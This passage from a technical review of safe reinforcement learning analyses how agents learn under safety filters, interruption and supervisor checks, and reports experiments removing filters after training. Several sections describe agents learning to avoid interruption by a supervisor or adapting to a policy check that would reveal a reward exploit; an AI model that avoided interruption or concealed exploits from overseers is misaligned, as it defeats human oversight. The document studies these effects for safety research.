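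*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes the difference to off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation fails, because the modified Sarsa is on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning. They start from the Markov decision process, the formal name for the standard model of states, actions and rewards. Their modified-action version adds one more part,

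P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this equals π(a | s). For the filter at the ledge, P_A(turn | π, ledge) = 1 whatever the policy is. Because P_A can depend on the entire policy, the model also covers damaged motors, rounding errors from compressing a network, and a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

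Langlois and Everitt then show that three objectives lead to the same policies in an ordinary decision process but to different policies when something modifies the actions.

**Reward maximisation** looks for the policy that earns the highest return while the filter is active, including when it overrides actions. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variants of a policy and keeping those that score well. At the ledge every policy earns 1, so this objective does not favour proposing "turn".

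**Bellman optimality** is the condition behind Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].

P_A does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the same with and without overrides. At the ledge, the solution's values are −100 for "forward" and 1 for "turn", and a policy based on them would be safe with the filter off.

**Policy value** updates use the value of a specific next action, a′, instead of the maximum. If the update draws a′ from the policy (Langlois and Everitt call this virtual Sarsa), the solution again ignores overrides. If it uses the action that is executed (empirical Sarsa), the solution accounts for later overrides but ignores any override of the current action. Empirical Sarsa has no solution in some environments.

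| Algorithm | Accounts for an override now | Accounts for later overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | yes | yes |
| Q-learning | no | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | no | yes |

An algorithm that ignores overrides is desirable if the filter will be removed, because it chooses its policy as if every action it proposes would be executed. An algorithm that adapts to overrides may come to rely on the filter, or may learn to avoid situations where overrides reduce its reward.

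### What the experiments found

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on small problems. In one, an agent walks to a goal on a grid two squares high and four wide, with a bottle of whisky on the direct path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are replaced with random ones that tend to lead away from the goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, because they value the rest of the path as if their own choices would still be carried out. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to go around it.

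In a second problem, a supervisor could interrupt the agent on its way to the goal. The algorithms that had avoided the whisky also learned to avoid interruption, while the two that drank it did not. No algorithm did what its designer would want in both problems, because the agent should adapt to the modification in the whisky problem but ignore it in the interruption problem.

In a third problem, the algorithms that ignored overrides earned less reward while the overrides continued. The supervisor stopped the agent whenever a check of its policy revealed that it would exploit a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept proposing the exploit, as they would have without a supervisor. They earned close to −3 per episode, although the intended behaviour would have earned about 2. Empirical Sarsa earned about 1, and evolution strategies earned the most by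 adapting to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, because these algorithms make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

We can infer little about PPO from these results. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, on a single choice between actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment mostly executed whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the first action and averaged −0.46, while evolution strategies averaged 0.55. REINFORCE divided its proposals almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt did not explain why it differed from the others, leaving that to future work. Orseau and Armstrong likewise left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

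### Does the result hold for a strict filter?

The claim that Q-learning ignores overrides depends first on which action is recorded. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning observes the executed action. They note that if it observed the proposed action instead, the override would become part of the environment's response and Q-learning would learn to account for it. If an engineer stores proposed actions, Q-learning therefore produces the tie at the ledge, as any other method would.

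The second condition concerns exploration. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values of the unmodified environment if the agent visits every combination of state and action infinitely often. Only executed actions count as visits. At the ledge, a strict filter always prevents the agent from executing "forward", so the theorem doesn't apply. The value of −100 still solves the Bellman equation, but the algorithm has no data from which to learn it. Random exploration doesn't help, because the filter overrides random proposals too. Langlois and Everitt state that the usual scheme of occasional random actions does not guarantee exploration in their setting.

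Orseau and Armstrong saw the same difficulty. They write that interrupting an agent with certainty in some situations can prevent convergence, so they let interruptions fail now and then. One schedule that satisfies their proof sets the chance of a random action on the nth visit to a state at 1/√n and the chance of interruption at 1 − 1/√n. Applied to the ledge, this means that the robot explores "forward" and is not stopped with probability

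½ × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/(2n).

This adds up to about five falls in the first 10,000 visits and about seven in the first million. Interruption becomes almost certain, but the expected number of falls still grows without limit, as the proof requires. That may be acceptable in simulation, but on hardware it defeats the purpose of the filter. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also qualifies the result, stating that Q-learning is safely interruptible "under conditions on exploration". *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives the short version, that off-policy algorithms are safely interruptible because what they learn does not depend on which policy collects the data.

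With a strict filter, Q-learning updates the values of the actions that run and leaves the rest at their initial values. Those initial values also affect other states. If turning earns −1 and "forward" stays at zero, the maximum at the ledge is zero, so Q-learning overestimates every path that leads there. An engineer who uses a table could start all values far below anything the robot can earn, say at −200. Safe actions would then rise to their true values, "forward" would stay at −200, and the robot would turn even without the filter. With a neural network, this isn't guaranteed, because training on other states can change the network's output for "forward".

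The same problem limits SAC when its critic trains on executed actions. If the critic's target uses an unfiltered proposal for the next step, the update has the form of virtual Sarsa, which in theory ignores overrides. But that proposal may be "forward" at the ledge, and the critic can only extrapolate its value. If the target uses the filtered action, as in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, the critic evaluates actions like those in its data. The update then resembles empirical Sarsa, so the critic values each path as if the filter will still be active at the end of it. It therefore rates a route along the ledge as being as safe as the filter makes it, and the policy may keep choosing that route after the filter is removed.

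## How filtering hides the cost of unsafe actions

The robot at the ledge had only two actions, but most robots choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to accelerate or how fast to turn. In that case, a filter also hides how unsafe each proposed action was, because it can replace a slightly unsafe proposal and an extremely unsafe one with the same action. Because the filter keeps the robot out of near-failure states, the policy gets no practice in recovering from them.

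### Action aliasing

Suppose the safe actions in some state range from −1 to 1, and executing action u gives a return of 1 − (u − 0.6)², so the best action is 0.6. A projection filter replaces every proposal above 1 with 1.

| Proposed action | Return without the filter | Executed action with the filter | Return with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.84 |
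| 5 | −18.36 | 1 | 0.84 |

Without the filter, the return falls steeply for actions above 1, which drives the policy back toward 0.6. With the filter, actions of 1.5 and 5 earn the same return, so the return no longer drives the policy back from 5. This is the same action aliasing as in the ledge example, and Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues analyse it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

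Random exploration helps only near the edge of the safe range. If a policy proposes 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16% of its proposals fall below 1. Most of these earn more than 0.84, so updates shift the average down. If the policy proposes 5 on average, the safe range is eight standard deviations away, and nearly every proposal earns 0.84. A policy can reach 5 through its initial weights or updates made in other states, even if it never earns more for doing so.

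Aliasing can also go unnoticed. Suppose the task rewards speed, so the best action is unsafe and the best safe action is 1. With the filter on, proposals of 1, 1.5 and 5 are all optimal, but only 1 is still safe when the filter is removed.

When actions have several dimensions, the filter can hide information about some of them and preserve it about others. In the earlier CBF example, the filter reduced the disc-shaped robot's proposed velocity from (1.5, 0.4) to (1.0, 0.4), where the first number is the speed toward the wall on its right and the second is the forward speed. The robot would execute the same action if the policy proposed (3, 0.4) or (10, 0.4), but a proposal of (1.5, 0.6) would become (1.0, 0.6). The policy can therefore still learn the right forward speed, but it can't learn how far its speed toward the wall exceeds the limit.

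Markgraf and colleagues state this generally for a convex set of safe actions, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let u_b be an action on the boundary of the set. Its normal cone contains every direction n that points straight out of the set at u_b:

n · (u − u_b) ≤ 0 for every safe action u.

Every unsafe proposal of the form u_b + ζn, with ζ > 0, has u_b as its closest safe action. All these proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward, so

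Q(s, u_b + ζn) = Q(s, u_b).

An accurate critic is therefore flat along n. On a straight edge the cone is a single ray, like the one through (1.5, 0.4) and (10, 0.4), but at a corner it is much larger. If a wall ahead also limited the robot's speed to 1.0, the filter would turn every proposal above 1.0 in both directions into (1.0, 1.0), and the policy would not learn what speed to propose in either direction.

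A simplex filter replaces every unsafe proposal in a state with the same backup action, so it aliases all of them, whatever their direction. Cao, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) that once such a filter triggers, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. But the backup action often earns less than an action at the edge of the safe range. If the backup in the table's example is −1, proposals of 1.5 and 5 both earn −1.56. The return is still flat above 1, but it drops sharply at the edge, which pushes a policy back toward the safe range if its exploration reaches both sides. This may help explain why Krasowski and colleagues counted fewer interventions with random replacement than with projection.

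Cao and colleagues avoid the flat region by blending the two actions:

executed action = (1 − λ) · proposed action + λ · backup action,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the state becomes riskier. At λ = 0.7 and a backup of −1, a proposal of 1.5 becomes −0.25 and a proposal of 5 becomes 0.8, so the two have different outcomes and the critic can learn to tell them apart. Blending also shrinks the policy's random exploration near danger. A blend can still be unsafe if the proposal is extreme enough, so the method allows a hard switch to the backup as well.

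### Filtering the environment or the policy

An engineer can build a projection filter into training in two ways. The simpler way is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The learning algorithm is unchanged, and the critic learns the value of proposed actions. The other way is to make the projection the last layer of the policy network. The critic then learns the value of executed actions, and each policy update backpropagates through the projection to the earlier layers.

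A policy can lose its training signal under either design. The difference is easiest to follow with a deterministic policy, one that outputs a single action per state without randomness. Such a policy improves by following the critic's slope. In the one-dimensional example, let the policy propose 5:

- With the filter in the environment, the critic's slope at 5 is zero, because every proposal above 1 has the same value.
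- With the filter as a layer, the critic's slope at the executed action, 1, is −0.8, which correctly favours a smaller action. But the update multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal. That rate is zero, since small changes to 5 still produce 1.

In several dimensions, a matrix called the Jacobian takes the place of this rate. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, derive it. When the constraints are linear, it is

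M = N Nᵀ,

where the columns of N are perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary. For the robot beside the wall, the only such direction is forward, so N = (0, 1)ᵀ. If the critic favours a change of (−0.8, 0.3), meaning less speed toward the wall and more speed forward, multiplying by M leaves (0, 0.3). The matrix has rank one instead of two, which means that it preserves changes in only one direction. At a corner the rank is zero and the policy receives no update from that state.

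Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, named this the zero-gradient problem. They warn that it can be especially severe early in training, when a new network's outputs are likely to be far outside the safe set. Their remedy uses the critic to find a better action inside the safe set, then trains the network to output that action, so the update doesn't pass through the projection. If the better action is 0.8 and the policy proposes 5, the squared error is 17.6, which pushes the policy strongly toward 0.8.

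Despite these differences, Markgraf and colleagues prove that the highest achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. This result applies to performance with the filter on and does not limit how unsafe an optimal policy's proposed actions can be.

For one family of algorithms, the two designs also produce identical updates. These algorithms use a stochastic policy, which draws actions at random from a distribution, and a critic that learns V(s) instead of Q(s, a). Since V depends only on the state, the critic's update is the same whichever action is recorded.

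Filtering complicates the policy update because the usual formula requires a smooth probability density over actions. If the policy proposes 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the filter changes 84% of the proposals to exactly 1, so the executed actions have no such density. Gros and colleagues show that the update is still correct if it combines the probability of the proposed action with the outcome of the executed one. An algorithm that treats the filter as part of the environment already does this.

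Advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method, belongs to this family. The proofs do not cover PPO or SAC, which modify the basic policy-gradient update. The equivalence also does not remove aliasing, so A2C still receives the same return for 1.5 and 5 under either design.

### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues compared the two designs with TD3, which uses a deterministic policy, and with A2C. They used four simulated tasks:

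- balancing a pendulum;
- holding a quadrotor at a fixed point in a vertical plane;
- steering a point-shaped robot to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which blocks the direct route;
- running a building's battery and heat pump to keep the indoor temperature near a set value at low electricity cost.

The best action is usually safe in the balancing tasks but usually unsafe in the navigation task, because the shortest route there passes close to an obstacle.

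They also tested three remedies, all of which penalise large corrections. When the filter is part of the environment, they subtract from the reward a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. When the filter is a layer, they either add that squared distance to the policy's training loss or train a second critic to predict the sum of future penalties. The distance loss is zero once a proposal is safe, so it can move the policy to the boundary of the safe set but not beyond it. The penalty critic also accounts for later interventions, so it can move the policy to actions well inside the safe set.

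The table shows average returns for TD3, with the average number of interventions per episode in brackets. Returns closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows results for the weight that gave the best return, out of four from 0.1 to 2. Each entry is an average over seven training runs, each tested with ten random seeds.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter as layer | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
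|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −10.5 (4) | −8.1 (1) | −7.5 (17) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
| Energy | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

Without a remedy, the layer did worse on every task except the pendulum, and several of its training runs failed to converge. Markgraf and colleagues say this is because the two problems have different sources. A critic is flat only if it is accurate, and a real network's errors leave some slope that may happen to help. The Jacobian removes the same directions from every update, however accurate the critic is.

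With a remedy, the layer matched or beat the penalised environment version on all four tasks, but it took roughly 4 to 12 times as long to train because every update requires differentiating the projection.

If an engineer wants to remove the filter, the intervention counts matter more than the returns. On the quadrotor, the policy with the filter in the environment needed 194 interventions per episode, apparently out of 200 steps, so it relied on the filter almost constantly. On the energy task, the penalty critic earned the best return but needed 12 interventions per episode. The reward penalty earned less but needed only 3, and with a weight of 1 it needed none and earned a return of −23.1. The filter stayed on in every test, so the experiments do not show how any of these policies would behave without it.

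As the theory predicts, A2C gave identical results under both designs without a remedy. It did very badly on the pendulum, with a return of −177 and 170 interventions per episode. A reward penalty with weight 0.5 improved the return to −24.6 and almost eliminated interventions. But in the navigation task, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered A2C's return from −22 to −56 and increased interventions from 66 to 100 per episode, apparently one at every step. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this task to the conflict between reaching the goal and staying safe.

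### Ignoring the projection in the update

The Jacobian blocks part of the update. Gros and colleagues show that leaving it out, which treats the executed action as if it were the proposal, generally biases the update. Omitting it works in the one-dimensional example, where the slope of −0.8 at the executed action goes straight to the policy and lowers its proposal from 5. But if the task rewards speed, so that the critic's slope at 1 is positive, every update raises the proposal. The filter keeps executing 1, and the proposal keeps growing.

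In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) measured the effect on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a floor with obstacles. They trained it with SAC and a projection filter, once with the exact Jacobian and once with the shortcut. On the test map that differed most from the training maps, the robot reached its goal in 61.4% of runs with the exact Jacobian and 6.2% with the shortcut. The same filter stayed on in both cases.

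Runaway proposals are a plausible cause, since obstacles often stand between the robot and its goal. Both versions had included a reward deduction for large corrections, which would restrain such proposals, and the effects of removing it fit this explanation. On a moderately changed map, the shortcut's success fell from 41.6% to 9.0% without the deduction, while the exact version's rose from 88.6% to 94.4%.

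### The coverage gap

A policy that avoids aliasing and proposes a safe action in every state of its training data may still fail without the filter, because the filter also affects which states the data contain. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues list this effect as an advantage, since training concentrates on safe areas and needs fewer samples. The disadvantage is that the data lack the near-failure states that an unfiltered policy may reach.

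Gadipudi and colleagues prove that switching the filter off changes the robot's behavior only once the policy proposes an action that violates the filter's condition. After that, the robot can enter states that never occurred in training, and the outcome depends on how the policy acts there.

A robot that commands its speed directly can illustrate this. Let h be its distance to a wall minus a safety margin of 0.1 m, so that a collision occurs at h = −0.1. The CBF condition allows a speed toward the wall of at most αh. If the policy exceeds this limit by ν, then after a time step Δt

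h_next = (1 − αΔt)h − Δt·ν.

Gadipudi and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a lower bound for circular obstacles and between disc-shaped robots. With α = 2 and steps of 0.05 seconds, the factor in front of h is 0.9. If a robot at h = 0 moves 0.4 m/s too fast for one step, it ends up 2 cm inside the margin. If it then obeys the condition, that intrusion shrinks by at least 10% with each step.

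Small errors therefore do not add up. If the excess speed always stays below α times the margin (0.2 m/s here), the robot never hits the wall, however long it runs.

This guarantee also requires the errors to be small inside the margin, where the policy has not been trained. At h = −0.02, the condition requires the robot to back away from the wall. A filtered robot never has a negative h, so it never has to back away, and its policy may not have learned to.

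Suppose the policy's error grows as the robot moves further from familiar states, so that ν = k|h| inside the margin. Each step then multiplies |h| by 1 + (k − α)Δt. With k = 1 the factor is 0.95, and the robot recovers. With k = 6 it is 1.2, so each error leads to a larger one. An intrusion of 2 cm grows to the full 10 cm in nine steps, less than half a second.

Gadipudi and colleagues also express coverage as a number. C is the largest factor by which the unfiltered policy visits any group of states more often than the training distribution does. For a margin ρ, the probability of being in collision with a given obstacle at a given step is at most

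C · E[ν²] / (αρ)²,

where E[ν²] is the average squared excess over the training states. If this average is 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical excess of 0.02 m/s, and αρ is 0.2, the bound is 1% for C = 1 and 20% for C = 20. If the policy can enter states that the training distribution never includes, no finite C exists, and a low error in training guarantees nothing. The gap matters in practice too, since their policies that learned only from executed actions still collided in 8% of unfiltered episodes.

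Filters that learn from data can have a similar gap. *FAITH* keeps earlier unsafe and near-boundary transitions in its replay buffer so that the filter's networks don't forget them. The task policy still has the gap, because it learns only from fresh, filtered runs. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic that learns only from the actions of a cautious safety policy. If that policy never grasps a bag that the robot has to move, for example, the critic gets little data about dragging the bag, which is the kind of action it will have to judge at deployment.

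### Late and early filters

The size of the gap depends partly on when the filter intervenes. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines the filter-inactive set as all states in which the filter leaves the proposed action unchanged. A filter that intervenes late has a larger inactive set, so the policy controls the robot in more states, including some close to danger.

For example, the acceleration-controlled robot from the first section starts 2 metres from the wall at 1 m/s, and its policy always proposes full throttle. A simplex filter that looks one 0.1-second step ahead lets it accelerate to 1.5 m/s before braking 1.38 metres from the wall. A CBF filter with α = 1 intervenes at once, so the robot never exceeds 1.1 m/s and passes the same point at about 1.05 m/s.

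The simplex filter's data include fast approaches and full braking. An algorithm that learns from executed actions can use these data to learn how to recover. The data are less useful to an algorithm that learns from proposed actions, because the backup controller did the braking and every unsafe proposal led to the same result.

The CBF filter's data contain no approach at 1.5 m/s, although the robot could still stop safely from that speed. Its coverage gap therefore begins further from the wall. But a policy that has learned to approach as slowly as the CBF filter requires has more room for error. At 1.38 metres and 1.05 m/s, it could mistakenly apply full throttle for about three steps and still stop in time. A policy that has learned to approach at 1.5 m/s hits the wall at about 0.35 m/s if it brakes one step late.

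Cinun and Hu's results suggest that the extra room can outweigh the wider gap. They compared two projection filters on their four-legged robot. One checked only the current state. The other also predicted a stopping manoeuvre and required it to stay clear of obstacles, so it had to intervene while the robot still had room to stop. They then tested the trained policies on the training maps, with each filter on and off.

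| Filter used in training | Failures, filter on | Failures, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the current state | 8.0% | 20.7% |
| Also predicts a stop | 0.3% | 4.9% |

A failure was a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The policy trained with the predictive filter failed less often without its filter than the other policy did with its filter on. Results varied widely between maps and seeds, and the 20.7% figure had a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. The comparison left out simplex filters. The unfiltered tests used familiar maps, so they show little about how either policy would cope with new obstacle layouts.

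## Switching the filter off

Cinun and Hu switched filters off on one simulated robot. Hamilton and colleagues appear to have run the largest published removal test. They trained 880 agents and ran every finished policy with and without a filter.

### The design of the test

The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. A pendulum run lasts 200 steps but ends early if the pendulum tilts more than 1 radian (57°) from upright, so a shorter run means a safety violation.

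In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target. It succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at a speed below 0.2 m/s, and crashes if it arrives faster. A run also fails if the spacecraft drifts more than 200 metres away or takes too long. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. A spacecraft within this limit can still crash, for example by arriving at 0.22 m/s.

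Hamilton and colleagues call a filter explicit if it has a formula for the safe set, and implicit if it simulates the backup controller instead. They built a simplex filter and a projection filter of each kind, four in all, and compared five ways of training:

- no filter and no penalty;
- no filter, with a penalty for safety violations;
- a filter, with the proposed action stored and no penalty;
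- a filter, with the proposed action stored and a penalty for interventions;
- a filter, with the executed action stored ("corrected action").

Each docking task had 40 configurations (four filters, five training methods, and PPO or SAC). The pendulum had 8, because it used only the implicit simplex filter and left out the second training method. Training each of the 88 configurations with ten random seeds produced 880 agents. Each agent then ran its task 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off, so every figure below averages 1,000 runs.

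### PPO with an implicit simplex filter

The table shows the PPO agents that trained with an implicit simplex filter and learned from their proposed actions. In the docking tasks, a violation is a step in which the agent exceeds the speed limit.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Interventions per run, filter on | Violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
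| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% | 153 | 152 |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% | 0.001 | 1.2 |

On the pendulum, these agents did no worse after the filter was removed. The task reward already favours staying upright, so a policy that maximises it is also safe. In docking, the agent earns reward for every metre of progress, which favours flying fast and conflicts with the speed limit.

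The corrected-action agents did worse. On the pendulum, the filter intervened about 28 times per run in the final tests, and removing it cut the average run from 200 steps to 65. In docking, PPO agents trained this way succeeded in at most 3% of runs with the filter on and in none with it off. These failures fit the earlier point that PPO assumes its training actions came from its own policy. SAC, which doesn't assume this, balanced the pendulum for all 200 steps after the same training, with or without the filter.

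Asked whether agents learn to depend on a filter, Hamilton and colleagues answer "sometimes". They write that the outcome varies between agents in the same configuration and that the random seed decides it. As evidence, they point to the larger standard deviations in the affected rows, such as 0.47 for the 34% success rate. But that number would be the same whether or not the agents differed. For a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p, the standard deviation over individual runs is

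√(p(1 − p)),

which is 0.47 for p = 0.34. Ten agents that each docked in a third of their runs would produce the same value as a group in which a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did. Only separate success rates for each agent could tell these cases apart.

The gap between a policy's success rates with the filter on and off measures how much the filter helps the policy, and it can be large even in agents that never trained with a filter. Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can form only in agents trained with a filter. Yet their 2D docking agents that trained with no filter and no penalty succeeded in 27% of runs without a filter and in 73% with the implicit simplex filter on, so they would count as dependent by the on/off criterion. To find out whether training with the filter did any harm, one has to compare the unfiltered runs of agents trained with and without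 it. The agents trained with it succeeded in 34% of unfiltered runs, which is no worse than the 27% for those trained without it.

### When success hides unsafe behaviour

Hamilton and colleagues' 2D docking results for PPO with the explicit simplex filter show that a test that measures only return and success can miss an unsafe policy.

| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Steps per run, filter off | Violations per run, filter off |
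|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 261 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 759 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 230 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 703 | 1.2 |

Once the filter was removed, agents trained with a filter but no penalty broke the speed limit on about two thirds of their steps. Agents trained with neither did so on about half. The filter had kept the spacecraft slow during training without teaching the policy to fly slowly. Success rate alone doesn't reveal this dependence, because it hardly changed when the filter was removed.

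In both pairs of rows, adding a penalty cut violations from more than 100 per run to about one. Adding a filter raised success but did not reduce violations. This agrees with Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion that a well-designed reward matters more than safe exploration. They rank training with a violation penalty and no filter as most effective overall, and training with a filter and an intervention penalty as best when exploration has to be safe.

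Return is also a poor guide here. For the agents trained with a filter and no penalty, it rose from −22.5 to −18.3 when the filter was off. In these evaluations, each intervention lowers the return by 0.001, and each step above the speed limit lowers it by at least 0.1. The 242 interventions per filtered run lowered the return by only 0.24, so the spacecraft must have exceeded the limit even with the filter on. The size of the loss suggests that it was slightly over the limit on most of the steps at which the filter intervened. Without the filter, it exceeded the limit by more, but the runs were shorter, so the total loss was smaller.

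The published tables cannot confirm this directly, because they count interventions when the filter is on and violations when it is off.

### Filters and algorithms compared

The choice of filter made a large difference in 2D docking. The table shows success rates for PPO with the filter on and off, and the violations that remained despite a penalty.

| Filter | Success without penalty, on / off | Success with penalty, on / off | Violations per run with penalty, filter off |
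|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85% / 83% | 88% / 89% | 1.2 |
| Implicit simplex | 92% / 34% | 73% / 46% | 148 |
| Explicit projection | 96% / 23% | 93% / 80% | 153 |
| Implicit projection | 96% / 19% | 95% / 77% | 156 |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex filter. They argue that a simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more on its own and collects more varied data. A projection filter steers the agent away from the boundary earlier, so the agent succeeds sooner but collects more repetitive data. Cinun and Hu's results instead favoured the filter that intervened earlier, but they compared only projection filters and used a different robot.

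The size of the penalty might explain why the implicit simplex filter did so much worse than the explicit one; the timing of interventions does not. Agents in the penalty configuration lost 0.001 for each intervention and at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. In 2D docking, the implicit simplex filter apparently kept the spacecraft below the limit, so its agents lost only the smaller amount, about 0.11 per run for 108 interventions. A successful run earns about 2. The explicit filter seems to have let its agents slightly exceed the limit, so they would have lost the larger amount as well.

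The same explanation fits 3D docking, where the implicit simplex filter also produced strongly negative returns while it was on, and where the penalty worked. But it can't be the full explanation, because the projection filters in 2D docking also seem to have let agents exceed the limit, and agents trained with those filters and a penalty still broke it on more than 150 steps per run once the filter was off. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

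In 3D docking, the implicit projection filter made the task almost impossible. It intervened at practically every step, and the three methods that trained with it had identical returns and success rates while it was on, so the policy apparently did not affect the outcome. Agents trained with a penalty instead of a filter succeeded in 80% of runs without this filter and 3% with it, so comparing results with the filter on and off in such a system mostly measures a fault in the filter.

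Hamilton and colleagues also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, and that PPO gained more from training with a filter. They suggest that PPO benefits from guidance because it mostly repeats what its current policy does, whereas SAC explores untried actions and a filter blocks the unsafe ones. The evidence that SAC is less dependent is thin. SAC never learned to dock, succeeding in 11% of attempts or fewer in every configuration, so removing the filter could not lower its success rate much. Hamilton and colleagues note that the reward had been designed for PPO. SAC's apparent independence therefore comes from the pendulum task, and in 2D docking, SAC agents trained with a filter and no penalty broke the speed limit on 250 to 400 steps per run without the filter.

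### Later removal tests

Two later studies compared policies trained with and without a filter, and both found that training with a filter could make a policy perform worse when it was removed.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all its apples first or to cut off its opponent. At every crossing, a preemptive shield computes the risk of a collision over the next few steps and blocks corridors that are too risky. The study also tested an "informed" shield, which deducts 100 points if the agent chooses a blocked action and does not execute the action. Agents learned by deep Q-learning, with a reward that encouraged risk-taking, then played 1,000 games with the shield on and 1,000 with it off.

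| Training | Wins, shield on | Wins, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Strict shield | 906 | 698 |
| Strict shield with deductions | 919 | 776 |
| Lenient shield with deductions | 925 | 741 |

The four agents performed almost equally well with the shield on, but the agent trained without a shield performed clearly better than the others when it was off. That agent had been penalized 100 points for every game it lost in training, including those that ended in a collision, so it had learned about collisions directly. The deductions used in shielded training made up less than half of the difference. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that these deductions may be harder to learn from because they apply to actions that could lead to a collision later, rather than to the collision itself.

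This may explain why Hamilton and colleagues' 2D docking agents lost little compared with the unfiltered baseline. Training included no penalty for speeding, so even agents trained without the filter had little reason to learn to avoid it.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested a simulated drone that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. Their projection filter plans 20 steps ahead to check that a safe path remains. They trained PPO agents with five seeds per setting and evaluated each from 100 starting points. The agents with a filter also began every training run in a safe state and received a penalty for each correction, equal to its squared size times a weight. The highest possible return is 250.

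| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a low weight, the policy could barely follow the path once the filter was off, although agents trained without a filter could follow it. The filter's corrections had probably kept the drone under control in training, so the policy had not learned to control it. A weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter on, so an engineer who tested only with the filter on would have chosen a policy that loses 85% of its return when the filter is removed.

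A weight of 10 removed the gap in average return, but the policies still broke the constraints when they flew without a filter, as did every other policy in the study. The figure-eight extends slightly beyond the permitted area, so a drone that follows it closely has to break a constraint. This is also why the agents trained without a filter earned more when they flew without one.

Other studies have also found severe failures. Gadipudi and colleagues saw collisions in 98% of episodes after removing the filter from SAC agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes agents as "overly reliant" on a shield that was suddenly switched off. Yang and colleagues also ran their policies with the filter on and off.

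### What a removal test should report

A removal test needs to measure both task success and safety violations, with the filter on and with it off. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) gives an extreme example, using robot policies that had learned from demonstrations and never trained with the filter. They completed about 80% of their tasks whether the filter was on or off. With it off, they were in an unsafe state 56% of the time and every run contained a violation, so no run succeeded safely.

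The intervention rate is useful because a policy that triggers no interventions in a set of tests should behave the same way in those tests with the filter off. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0% for a SAC policy that controls a simulated quadrotor, but states that this is not guaranteed outside the tested conditions. The rate stayed at zero when the quadrotor's thrust was disturbed. However, thrust affects altitude and the filter monitors tilt, so this result is weak evidence of how well the policy copes with such disturbances.

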